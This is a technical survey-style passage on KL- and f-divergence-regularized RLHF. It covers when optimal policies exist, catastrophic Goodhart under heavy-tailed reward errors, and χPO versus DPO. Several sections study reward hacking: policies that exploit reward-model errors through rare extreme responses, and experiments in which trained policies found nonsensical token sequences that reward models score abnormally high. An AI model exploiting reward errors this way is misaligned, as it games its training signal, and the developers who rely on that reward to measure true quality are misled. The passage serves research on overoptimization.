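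For a numerical case, let the reference policy score above t with probability 1/t³ for every t from 1 upwards. Three policies that each raise the average reward by 10 are:

| Threshold | Share of responses above it | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 150 | 0.098 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 0.00019 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 150 million | 0.0000003 |

The gain could be 10,000 instead of 10. Kwa and colleagues also check that a language model can do this token by token, because generation only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text.

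The proxy reward U is the sum of the true reward V and an error X. If V has light tails, a policy that barely diverges from the reference barely changes the average of V. Heavy-tailed errors can then produce policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no divergence and almost no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. This part of their argument does not require V and X to be independent.

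It shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. J is unbounded, so other policies also achieve arbitrarily high scores, and some of those improve the true reward too. Kwa and colleagues accept this and say that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They give one objective for which the bad outcome does follow, which applies a bounded function, such as the sigmoid, to the average proxy reward before subtracting the penalty. Beyond some point, more proxy reward barely raises this objective, so the divergence of the best policies shrinks to zero and the true reward returns to its starting value.

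For a fixed KL budget, they offer only a plausibility argument. A policy can adjust the quality of ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward's errors, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the average proxy reward is enormous, giving up some quality to free part of the budget lowers the reward less than exploiting less often would. This is an argument about a pressure on training and not a proof, because rare exploits use so little of the budget that plenty remains for quality.

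Light-tailed errors lead to a better outcome if they are also independent of V. Suppose V is normal with variance 1 and X is normal with variance 4. Tilting by exp(U/β) shifts the mean of V by 1/β and the mean of X by 4/β. Only a fifth of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, but the true reward still grows without bound as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues state this limit for light-tailed V and X in general, provided that V has no upper bound. Their statement is slightly too broad, because their definition of light tails includes the exponential distribution. With exponential rewards, no optimal policy exists at small β, so the limit is undefined. Tails that fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do, avoid this problem.

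Kwa and colleagues find a similar split without a KL penalty. They keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining responses returns to its original value as the threshold rises. If the tails are light enough, the average grows without limit.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n sampling when the true reward is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As n grows, the average true reward approaches its maximum if the errors are normal and returns to the reference average if they are heavy-tailed. If the errors have exponential tails of scale b, it levels off between the two, at the average true reward after tilting the reference by exp(V/b). So b plays the role of β no matter how many samples one draws.

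Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as the tails do. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with standard deviation 2. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from responses in that range, so the average true reward cannot exceed 1 in the limit of strong selection on the score. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors are normal but their spread depends on the true reward, best-of-n converges to the true reward at which the spread is largest. If the spread is largest for bad responses, best-of-n with large n does worse than picking a response at random.

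### What measurements of reward models show

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one from OpenAssistant built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had generated. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly a power-law tail decays.

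The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on text from Llama. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether they were heavy-tailed in the technical sense. The results on Llama text are more relevant, because whether an optimal policy exists depends on the scores of responses that a plausible reference policy writes.

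Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time gains about 0.02 in average reward, and its KL divergence from Llama is 13.35 nats. This would increase the penalized reward only if β were below about 0.0014, far less than the 0.03 and 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries.

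They conclude that both models are consistent with light tails. The evidence supports this for ordinary text, but a sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens once in a million responses, and the search covered a tiny part of the space. Simulations by Gui and colleagues show how hard heavy tails can be to detect. When the errors came from a Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, the true reward kept rising up to 512 samples per prompt, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the reference average.

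Later work broadly agrees about ordinary prompts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on them. To get heavy tails to study, they raised the absolute value of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This kind of transformation preserves every ranking but can change whether an optimal policy exists. If the original rewards are normal, Z is finite at every β. Squaring them while keeping their signs gives exponential tails, so an optimum exists only if β is large enough. Any power above 2 makes Z infinite at every β.

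Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed rewards, using GRPO with a KL penalty and β = 1. The proxy reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from the reference, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. This resembles ordinary overoptimization, in which pushing a proxy too far lowers the true reward, more than it resembles catastrophic Goodhart, because the collapse came at large divergences rather than vanishing ones. The existence of cheap, extreme policies doesn't mean that GRPO finds them. (In the same experiments, a penalty that punishes large probability ratios more severely than KL does prevented the collapse.)

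Their other experiment trained a policy based on Qwen3-1.7B directly against Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model based on Llama. The reward model received the policy's token IDs without the prompt and without conversion to text, which let the policy find nonsensical sequences with abnormally high scores. Under a KL penalty, the rewards became heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's score for the decoded text first rose and then fell.

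So a reward model that looks harmless on ordinary text can give extreme rewards to other inputs. But this experiment measured rewards under a policy trained to exploit the reward model, whereas Z depends on rewards under the reference policy. Optimization shifts probability towards the upper tail even when Z is finite, so the result does not show that no optimal policy existed. The setup also removed safeguards found in normal training, where the policy usually has to produce text that the reward model reads alongside the prompt.

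Gui and colleagues looked for the effects of bad tails in public data with 32 responses per prompt from four models on five tasks. They checked whether the correctness of the top-scored response eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. Such declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In their own tests on mathematics, with 256 answers per problem and four reward models, no reward model showed a statistically supported decline when given both the question and the answer. One did when given only the answers, with correctness peaking at 4 candidates and falling 6 percentage points by 256.

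*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also applies the Hill estimator to rewards, separately for each prompt, but first rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. It uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Because the rescaled rewards are bounded, Z is finite at every β, so a heavy tail in this sense does not prevent an optimal policy from existing.

### Finite vocabularies and length limits

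A real language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length, so it can write only finitely many responses. If each response has a finite reward, the reward has an upper bound and an optimal policy exists at every positive β. On this view, the failures above occur only in idealized mathematical settings.

The objection is correct that an optimal policy exists. Kwa and colleagues concede this in a footnote, and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. But the objection doesn't establish that the optimum describes anything a developer will see.

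In the exponential example with β = 0.5, an optimum does exist if no response scores above 100. Its density is proportional to e^r, so nearly all its probability lies within a few points of the cap, and its average reward is 99. It diverges from the reference by 98 nats, and its value is 50. Raising the cap to 200 doubles the value, and the optimum depends almost entirely on where the cap is. The reference policy scores above 99 about once in e^99 responses, or once in 10^43, so nobody will find out what those responses are by sampling from it. The same happens with the entropy bonus. If each extra token lowers the reward too little, a length limit restores an optimum, but the optimal policy writes random tokens up to or close to the limit.

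A single faulty score can have the same effect. Suppose Starling had given a score of 100, instead of 2.24, to a sequence with a log-probability of −1,340, and every other response scored about 0. At β = 0.05 the optimal policy would write that sequence practically every time, because 100/0.05 is 2,000, well above 1,340. Finding it by sampling from the reference would take around 10^582 attempts. The closed form would predict a model that outputs this one nonsense sequence. A real training run might never encounter the sequence, in which case the faulty score would have no effect on it.

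*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives a bound that quantifies this gap for one method. The method draws N responses from the reference policy, weights each by exp(r/β), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. If Z is finite, the resulting policy approaches π* as N grows. But its KL divergence from the reference is at most log N nats. With a million samples that is at most 13.8 nats, far short of an optimum that is 98 or 1,340 nats from the reference.

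Reinforcement learning can move farther from the reference policy because each round samples from the updated policy instead of the original reference. To reach a very high-scoring response, it still needs intermediate responses whose rewards increase along the way. The attack on Skywork-Reward-V2 shows that such a path to nonsensical, high-scoring sequences can exist. If a high-scoring sequence is isolated, no intermediate rewards guide training toward it.

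## How the conditions change with other penalties

The KL problem can have no optimal policy when rewards are extreme, because KL penalizes rare responses only lightly. Even for a response that π_ref produces once in a billion samples, the penalty is only about 21 nats per unit of probability. Other penalties treat rare responses more or less severely, which changes which rewards have an optimal policy and the shape of that policy.

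### A solution for the whole family

For a policy q, let w(y) = q(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which q changes the probability of response y. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence D_f(q || π_ref) is the average of f(w) under π_ref. Four choices of f matter here:

- w log w gives KL(q || π_ref), the usual penalty.
- −log w gives KL(π_ref || q), which papers on RLHF call forward KL.
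- ½(w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. Some papers leave out the ½.
- ½|w − 1| gives total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

With these definitions, the first three penalties are nearly equal when q is close to π_ref, so the same β then gives about the same penalty strength for all three.

The objective is the average under π_ref of w r − β f(w), where w is never negative and averages 1. Because w averages 1, we can subtract any constant c from the reward and add it back outside:

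J_f(q) = c + the average under π_ref of [w(r − c) − β f(w)].

Now we can pick the best w for each response separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(w) = (r − c)/β, so

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − c)/β).

If (r − c)/β is at or below f′(0), the best choice is w = 0. If some value of c makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the averages are finite, the resulting policy is optimal because no other policy does better on any single response. For KL, f′(w) = log w + 1, and the formula reduces to the tilted distribution.

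If f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight segments, each response has only one best w and the optimum is unique.

The behavior of f′ near zero determines whether the optimal policy can give a response zero probability. Under KL and forward KL, f′ falls to minus infinity as w approaches zero, so restoring a tiny amount of probability to a dropped response always lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the reward. Under chi-squared, f′(0) is −1, so the optimal policy drops every response whose reward is at least β below c.

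### The three-response problem under three penalties

Responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The optimal probabilities of (A, B, C) are:

| β | Chi-squared | KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.672, 0.212, 0.116) | (0.671, 0.212, 0.117) | (0.670, 0.212, 0.118) |
| 1 | (0.420, 0.320, 0.260) | (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) | (0.319, 0.167, 0.514) |
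| 0.5 | (0.140, 0.440, 0.420) | (0.092, 0.193, 0.715) | (0.169, 0.094, 0.737) |
| 0.2 | (0, 0.333, 0.667) | (<0.001, 0.013, 0.986) | (0.069, 0.039, 0.892) |
| 0.1 | (0, 0, 1) | (<0.001, <0.001, >0.999) | (0.035, 0.020, 0.945) |

Under the chi-squared penalty, w is linear in the reward. While the policy keeps all three responses, c is the reference policy's average reward, 0.4, and w = 1 + (r − 0.4)/β. As β shrinks, A's probability reaches zero at β = 0.4 and B's at β = 0.1. Under the forward KL penalty, w = β/(c − r), where c lies above the best reward and approaches it as β shrinks. When β is small, the probability of bad responses falls only in proportion to β, so A still has 3.5% at β = 0.1.

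At β = 10 the choice of penalty hardly matters. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a penalty on one direction of KL or the other. Both penalties gave similar reward at the same divergence. The paper attributes this to the policy staying close to the reference, and speculates that the results might differ in long training runs.

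The penalties differ most on rare responses. Suppose that π_ref writes one response with probability one in a million, and that this response has reward 1 while all others have reward 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes it about 0.001% of the time under chi-squared, 2.2% under KL and 90% under forward KL. Forward KL averages over responses from π_ref, which almost never writes this one, so nearly all of the penalty comes from taking probability away from the other responses. If the policy writes the rare response with probability s, the penalty is about −β log(1 − s), however rare the response is under π_ref. Forward KL therefore offers almost no protection if the high reward is an error in the reward model.

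### What each penalty requires of the reward

For the same reason, forward KL has no optimum when the reward has no upper bound. A policy can give half its probability to responses scoring above m, which raises expected reward by at least about m/2 for a penalty of about 0.69β. J therefore grows without limit as m increases, whatever the value of β. This happens even with normally distributed rewards, which have an optimum at every β under KL.

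An optimal policy exists under much weaker conditions with a chi-squared penalty than with KL. Since w grows linearly with the reward, the average reward of the optimal policy depends on the average of r² under π_ref. If that average is finite, an optimum exists at every β. If very high rewards make it infinite, J has no upper limit at any β. KL requires a finite average of exp(r/β), a condition that depends on β.

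When the rewards are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the KL problem has no optimum at β = 1. The chi-squared optimum at β = 1 multiplies each reference probability by the reward. Its average reward is 2, its divergence is 0.5 and its value is 1.5.

Heavy-tailed rewards can also have an optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty. When the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, no optimum exists under a KL penalty at any β, but the average of r² is 3, so one exists under a chi-squared penalty at every β. In the earlier example with these rewards, policies that raised the average reward by 10 had smaller KL divergence as they relied on rarer responses. Their chi-squared divergence grows instead, from about 22,000 for the policy that uses rewards above 1,000 to about 22 million for the one that uses rewards above a million.

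*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives the solution for a family of power divergences that connects these cases. When α is above 1, w grows like the reward to the power 1/(α − 1). An unbounded reward therefore needs a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), which is the second moment for chi-squared (α = 2) and the eleventh for α = 1.1. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches KL and the required order goes to infinity.

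An upper bound on the reward guarantees an optimum under KL, but not under forward KL. Suppose the k-th response has a reward of 1 − 1/k and a reference probability of 1/2ᵏ. The constant c must be at least 1, since otherwise w would be negative for some responses. At c = 1 the formula gives w = βk, and the probabilities sum to 2β. A larger c gives a smaller sum, so if β is below ½, no value of c makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.25, half of the probability is left over, and a policy always gains by moving it to a later response. With finitely many responses an optimum exists, but almost all of that leftover half goes to the few best responses, however rare they are.

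The total variation penalty is β for each unit of probability moved, regardless of which response receives it. The best policy therefore moves all the probability from every response whose reward is more than β below the maximum to a response with the highest reward. In the three-response problem at β = 1, moving A's probability to C raises the expected reward by 2 per unit and the penalty by 1. Moving B's probability to C raises both by 1, so every policy that never answers A and answers B between 0% and 20% of the time is optimal, with a value of 1.1. With the rewards 1 − 1/k and any β below 1, no optimal policy exists, because whichever response receives the first response's probability, another has a higher reward.

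| Penalty | w as the reward r rises | Can drop responses? | Unbounded rewards with an optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | linear, cut off at zero | yes | those with a finite average of r² |
| KL | exponential | no | those with a finite average of exp(r/β), and a finite mean after tilting |
| Forward KL | β/(c − r) | no | none |
| Total variation | all or nothing, apart from ties | yes | none |

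### Conditions in three papers from 2026

Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, treat the problem for general outcomes, including continuous ones. They minimize a nonnegative loss, which corresponds to a reward that never exceeds zero, so their results do not cover unbounded rewards. They make three assumptions:

- f is strictly convex and differentiable.
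- Some constant makes the formula for w positive on the whole support of the reference and makes the probabilities sum to 1.
- The loss takes more than one value. Only the version with a cap on the divergence needs this.

They prove that, under the first two assumptions, the penalized problem has exactly one solution, given by the formula above without a cut-off. If the third assumption also holds, the same distribution is the only solution to the capped problem when the cap equals that distribution's divergence. They also show that if their formula works for one penalty weight, it works for every larger one.

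The second assumption excludes any solution that gives an outcome zero probability. In the three-response problem, the chi-squared penalty satisfies this assumption for β above 0.4 and violates it below. (The chi-squared formula printed in the paper has an error, since its probabilities sum to one half.) The total variation penalty violates the first assumption. Daunas and colleagues say it is still an open problem whether a solution exists when these assumptions fail.

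With finitely many responses and finite rewards, all four penalties have at least one optimum, because the set of policies is closed and bounded and J_f is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its values along a convergent sequence of policies can't approach anything higher than its value at the limit. Latham and Moharrami prove the stronger result that the optimum is unique and follows the formula with the cut-off. They assume that f is strictly convex with a continuous derivative for positive w, and that the reference policy gives every response positive probability. With infinitely many responses, the response-by-response argument still covers every case in which a suitable c exists, including chi-squared policies that give some responses zero probability.

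Latham and Moharrami need this result for a problem with two rewards, fitted to the choices of two groups of labelers. The policy maximizes one average reward minus the penalty, while keeping the other average reward above a floor. This amounts to adding a multiple of the second reward to the first and searching for the right multiple. They warn that the search can behave worse when the optimal policy gives some responses zero probability. For instance, once the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty always answers C, changing the multiple may not change the policy.

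*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter conditions because its algorithms need a formula without a cut-off. The reference policy must have full support, and f′ must be invertible and undefined at zero. KL, forward KL and the sum of chi-squared and KL meet these conditions, but pure chi-squared and total variation do not. The paper also assumes that a normalizing constant exists, which is true with finitely many responses but can fail under forward KL with infinitely many.

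### The statistical case for chi-squared

So far we have assumed the reward is known. In practice, developers estimate it from a limited number of comparisons, and the estimate is usually least reliable for responses that rarely appear in the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that chi-squared is the right penalty for this problem.

Suppose the comparisons use responses from π_ref, and let e(y) be the error in the estimated reward. A policy q experiences an average absolute error equal to the average under π_ref of w|e|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

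√(average of w² under π_ref) × √(average of e² under π_ref).

More comparisons reduce the second factor. The average of w² in the first factor is the policy's coverage coefficient, which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. In the three-response problem, the coverage coefficient is 1.4 for a policy that always answers A and 10 for one that always answers C. A chi-squared penalty therefore penalizes the same quantity that limits how wrong the estimated reward can be. A KL penalty does not, because a policy can have a tiny KL divergence and a very large coverage coefficient.

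Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method, χPO. DPO has to recover a reward from any policy, which is impossible with the chi-squared penalty alone because a dropped response could have any sufficiently low reward. Adding the KL penalty to the chi-squared one fixes this by keeping every probability positive. The resulting loss is DPO's with log w replaced by w + log w. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal w is at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, instead of exp(R/β) with the KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, 1 + R/β is 21 and exp(R/β) is about 485 million. *Beyond Reverse KL*, an earlier paper by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, had already extended DPO to other f-divergences.

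The main theorem for χPO bounds how far its average true reward can fall below any other policy's. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the gap is at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage coefficient. So χPO is competitive with every policy that the data cover well. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst coverage among all the policies that the model can represent.

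In one of the paper's examples, the reference policy gives a safe response probability ½ and each of two rare responses probability 1/(2n). The safe response has reward ½, one rare response has reward 1, and every other response has reward 0. When n is large, there is about a 13.5% chance that n comparisons include neither rare response. The data then can't distinguish the good rare response from the bad one, and the fitted reward may be higher for the bad one.

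Suppose it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05. The KL optimum for the fitted reward puts 96% probability on the bad response and 4% on the safe one, while the pure chi-squared optimum puts 99.4% on the safe one. But β = 0.05 is a poor choice for KL here. At β = 0.145 the KL optimum puts 94% on the safe response, while chi-squared stays above 99% for every β from 0.05 to 0.25. In this example, the main advantage of chi-squared is that it is less sensitive to the choice of β. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that for some problems DPO fails at every β.

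### Does the better guarantee give a better model?

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on one task, summarizing Reddit posts, with a model of about 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The win rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
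| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and χPO are practically tied at their best settings, since the 0.7-point gap between them is smaller than either standard error. With a small β or long training, DPO collapses and χPO mostly doesn't, as in the small example.

Part of the gap may arise because the same β has a different effect in each method. χPO adds two penalties, so near the reference policy it penalizes departures about twice as strongly as DPO does at the same β, and the difference grows farther from the reference. Huang and colleagues found that χPO stayed much closer to the reference. A fairer test would compare the methods at equal divergence, or let DPO use larger values of β. The table does neither, so it is good evidence that χPO is easier to tune, but little evidence that it produces a better model once both methods are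 well tuned.

The theorem is also consistent with this outcome. Its bound contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5, so it gives little information at typical dataset sizes. The best β depends on quantities that developers don't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if the choices don't come from such a reward, no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind.

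The assumption that the comparisons come from π_ref matters in practice, because developers often use comparisons between responses from other models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tested χPO and DPO in a problem with three responses. χPO did better than DPO when the data matched the reference policy. When they differed, χPO settled on a worse response. Its penalty is based on π_ref, so it measures uncertainty only if π_ref resembles the data. Here it treated responses that were likely under π_ref as well measured and discounted the high estimate for the best response.

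Other theoretical comparisons favor chi-squared, with qualifications. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that KL does worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but that the two differ little if the policy can't move far from the reference. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to preference labels that are corrupted or randomized for privacy.

Wu and colleagues study training that keeps collecting new comparisons. Their bounds are tighter for the sum of chi-squared and KL than for KL alone, and looser for forward KL. In simulations with 10 possible responses, the summed penalty also left smaller gaps to the optimum than KL did. But they measure each gap from the optimum of that penalty's own objective, so a smaller gap doesn't mean a higher true reward.

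Wu and colleagues also report a 2025 proof by Zhao and colleagues that learning from a fixed dataset with a KL penalty can succeed when the data cover only a single good policy. DPO's weaker guarantee may therefore be due as much to the algorithm, and to evaluating its results by reward without the penalty, as to the KL penalty itself.

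## Optimal policies over many steps

The tilted distribution assigns a probability to each whole response, but a language model chooses one token at a time. An agent (a model that acts through tools or in conversation) also receives replies between its choices. In both cases we can find the optimal policy by solving a single-step problem at each step, starting from the last. The result is the tilted distribution again if the text alone determines what happens next, but a different policy if replies are random.

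### From whole responses to single tokens

In *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), the state s is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is s with that token appended. Each token may have a reward r(s, a), although in RLHF usually only the last one does. The objective is the expected sum, over all steps, of the reward minus β times the KL divergence at that step. Without discounting, these penalties add up to β times the KL divergence over full trajectories (*KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, 2025), so the objective is still J.

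Now define two functions:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V(s′) over possible next states,

V(s) = β log of the average of exp(Q(s, a)/β) over actions a drawn from π_ref,

with V = 0 once the response has ended. These are the soft Bellman equations. The soft value V(s) is the most that any policy can still get, in reward minus penalty, starting from s. Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the next action is a.

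At the last token nothing follows, so Q is just the reward. Choosing that token is the single-step problem, with V(s) as its best value. One token earlier, choosing a earns r(s, a) and leads to a state from which the most one can still get is V(s′). This is again a single-step problem, with Q(s, a) as the reward. Continuing back to the prompt gives

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β).

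In each state, any other choice of probabilities loses β times its KL divergence from this one. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) adds up these losses and shows that a policy falls short of the optimum by β times the KL divergence between its distribution over whole paths and that of π*. This extends both the single-step identity and the proof of uniqueness to many steps and random transitions.

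We can check this with the earlier example, in which responses A, B and C earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose B and C begin with the same token and A with a different one. The reference policy writes the shared token 30% of the time, then continues to B with probability 2/3 and to C with probability 1/3. At β = 1, the soft value after the shared token is ln(⅔e + ⅓e²) = 1.453. Tilting by this value raises the shared token's probability from 30% to 64.7%. Tilting at the next step raises the probability of continuing to C from 33.3% to 57.6%. Multiplying the two tilted probabilities gives C a probability of 37.3%, the same as in the earlier example.

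If the reference policy finishes the response, the average reward is 1.333. The soft value is higher, at 1.453, because the optimal policy goes on to favor C. Tilting by the average reward instead of the soft value would give the shared token a probability of only 61.9%.

The agreement is general. When the text determines the next state, Q(s, a) is r(s, a) + V(s′), so

β log[π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

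When we sum this over the tokens of a response, the intermediate soft values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the prompt's soft value, β log Z. The product of the per-token probabilities is therefore the tilted distribution. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) states that the optimal policy's distribution over outputs is also the tilted one for generators, such as diffusion models, in which the total reward depends only on the final state.

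The equation also limits what one can infer about rewards from token probabilities. In the example, the shared token earns no reward itself, but its log-ratio is 0.768 because it raises the soft value. Rafailov and colleagues use the older result that adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also show that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward, such as β log(π/π_ref), so one can't predict anything from calling a model optimal unless one knows the reward independently.

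### When the environment answers at random

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while B always gives 0.5. The reference policy picks each half the time, and β = 0.25. Both actions have Q = 0.5, so the optimal policy also picks each half the time. One might instead apply the single-step formula to whole trajectories, multiplying each one's reference probability by exp(reward/β).

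| Outcome | Reward | Reference policy | Optimal policy | Reweighted trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 1 | 25% | 25% | 77.6% |
| A fails | 0 | 25% | 25% | 1.4% |
| B | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 21.0% |

Reweighting gives A a share of 79% and makes A produce its reward 98% of the time. No policy can achieve the 98%, because the agent controls only its choice, not the outcome. An agent that chose A 79% of the time would still get an average reward of 0.5, but its penalty would be 0.045, so its value would be 0.455 instead of 0.5.

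*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains that the error arises because reweighting whole trajectories replaces the plain average over next states with a soft maximum, so one very good outcome can dominate many bad ones. In the example, this gives A a value of 0.25 × ln[(e⁴ + 1)/2], or 0.83. Even if B gave a certain reward of 0.8, reweighting would choose A 53% of the time, whereas the optimal policy would choose it 23% of the time. The paper corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and optimizing only the policy, which gives the soft Bellman equations above. Of all the trajectory distributions that a policy can produce, the resulting policy's distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reweighted one.

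The optimal policy reweights trajectories by reward minus luck. Luck is the sum, over all the replies, of how much better each one turned out than the average reply to that action. In the example, when A succeeds, the reward is 1 and the luck is 0.5, and when it fails, the reward is 0 and the luck is −0.5. Reward minus luck is 0.5 in both cases, the same as for B.

The distinction also affects whether an optimum exists. If the policy can select among the earlier heavy-tailed rewards, which exceed t with probability 1/t³, no optimum exists at any β. If a tool draws the reward at random instead, only the average of 1.5 enters Q, and an optimum exists at every β.

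### Agents trained over many turns

A typical agent alternates between writing an action and reading a reply. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an action may be a block of code and the reply its output. Tests of the environment's final state then give a reward of 0 or 1. The reply's tokens enter the context, but the environment generates them, so its probabilities are the same for the trained and the reference policy and cancel from the KL penalty.

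Only the model writes within a turn, so the optimal policy tilts the probability of each action as a whole, as if the action were a complete response. The action's reward is the average soft value over the replies that might follow. This averaging matters even when the reply is already determined, for example by whether a file exists, if the agent can't tell from its context what the reply will be.

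This creates a problem for methods that select whole trajectories. Suppose one approach to a task succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, and chance in the environment decides whether each attempt succeeds. The reference policy uses the two approaches equally often. If developers train a model to imitate only the successful trajectories, it will use the better approach 0.9/1.4, or 64%, of the time. Reweighting trajectories by exp(reward/β) never exceeds this share, however small β is. The optimal policy uses the better approach 83% of the time at β = 0.25 and 98% at β = 0.1. Selecting by success leads the model to use the less reliable approach too often because it treats lucky outcomes as evidence of good choices.

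Reinforcement learning that penalizes only the agent's own tokens avoids this error in its objective, because the environment supplies replies at their true frequencies. It may still need many attempts to tell a good action from a lucky one. The reward often arrives only at the end. *EPO* (2025), for example, trains agents in two simulated environments where the only reward is a 0 or 1 on the final turn.

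Random replies also weaken a guarantee about how far the optimal policy can move from the reference. If each of H steps gives a reward between 0 and 1 and the text determines the next state, any trajectory's probability under π* is at most e^(H/β) times its probability under the reference. With random replies, some trajectories can exceed this limit, because an agent may repeatedly choose actions with good prospects and be unlucky each time, so that the log-ratios grow while the reward does not.

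Liu proves a weaker bound for discounted problems, where H is the effective number of steps. An event with probability p under π* has probability at least e^(−c₁H/β) p^(1 + c₂H/β) under π_ref, for some constants c₁ and c₂. The reference policy can therefore produce anything the optimal policy does often, but it may produce the optimal policy's rarer behavior far less often than the simple limit implies.

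### Regularized Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The backward derivation requires a last step, so existence and uniqueness need another argument when there isn't one. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) give that argument in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. They subtract a penalty on the action probabilities in each state and prove that with finitely many states and actions, a discount and a strongly convex penalty, exactly one policy is optimal from every starting state.

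Strong convexity means that the penalty curves upward at least as much as some parabola. It ensures that each state has only one best distribution over actions once the values of the next states are known. The KL penalty and the chi-squared penalty with a uniform reference are both strongly convex. Total variation is not, and it allows ties, as the earlier examples showed.

Discounting multiplies the rewards and penalties of each successive step by another factor of γ, a number below 1. Levine and Liu both treat this as a process that stops with probability 1 − γ after every step. If two guesses for the value of every state differ by at most d, applying the soft Bellman equations once to each gives results that differ by at most γd. Repeating this step therefore makes every guess converge to the same values, and the equations have exactly one solution.

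Bounded rewards keep those values finite. If no step gives a reward above 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Geist and colleagues don't need to assume this kind of bound separately, because a finite table of rewards always has a largest entry.

A limit on response length can replace discounting, since the backward derivation then ends after finitely many steps. Without either, an optimum may not exist even if rewards are bounded. This happened with the entropy bonus over all strings when the penalty for each extra token was too small. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) treats a third case, in which the objective is the average reward per step.

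Discounting also changes the objective. At γ = 0.99, a reward after 500 tokens counts for only 0.7% as much as the same reward at the start. The penalties on later tokens shrink too, so the penalties no longer add up to the KL divergence over whole responses, and the tilted distribution is no longer optimal. Rafailov and colleagues note that RLHF typically doesn't use discounting.

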